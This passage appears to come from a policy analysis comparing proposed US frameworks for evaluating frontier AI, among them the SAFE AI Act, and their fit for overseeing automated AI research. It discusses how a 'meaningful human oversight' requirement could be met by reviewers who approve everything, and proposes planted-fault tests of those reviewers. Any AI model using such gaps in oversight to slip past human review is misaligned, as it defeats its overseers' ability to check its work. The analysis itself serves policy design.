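| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI and certified assessors | Periodic measurement of progress | CAISI can only advise |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom companies may pay | Reports of imminent severe risks | Research automation is not a listed risk |
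| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Evaluations of advanced models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release | Internal research could start before approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Tests before internal or external use | Most measures start after 18 months |

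The SAFE AI Act fits the problem best, because its evaluators would see models before companies use them for research. CAISI could also limit how fast capabilities grow, and Hashim argues that its power to require human oversight would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The strength of that power would depend on what counts as "meaningful" oversight. If a person who approves everything satisfies the requirement, companies could fully automate the research and still comply. CAISI could prevent this by making companies show that their reviewers catch planted faults.

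The bill's timing is harder to fix. The government would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt development, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for having an automated AI researcher.
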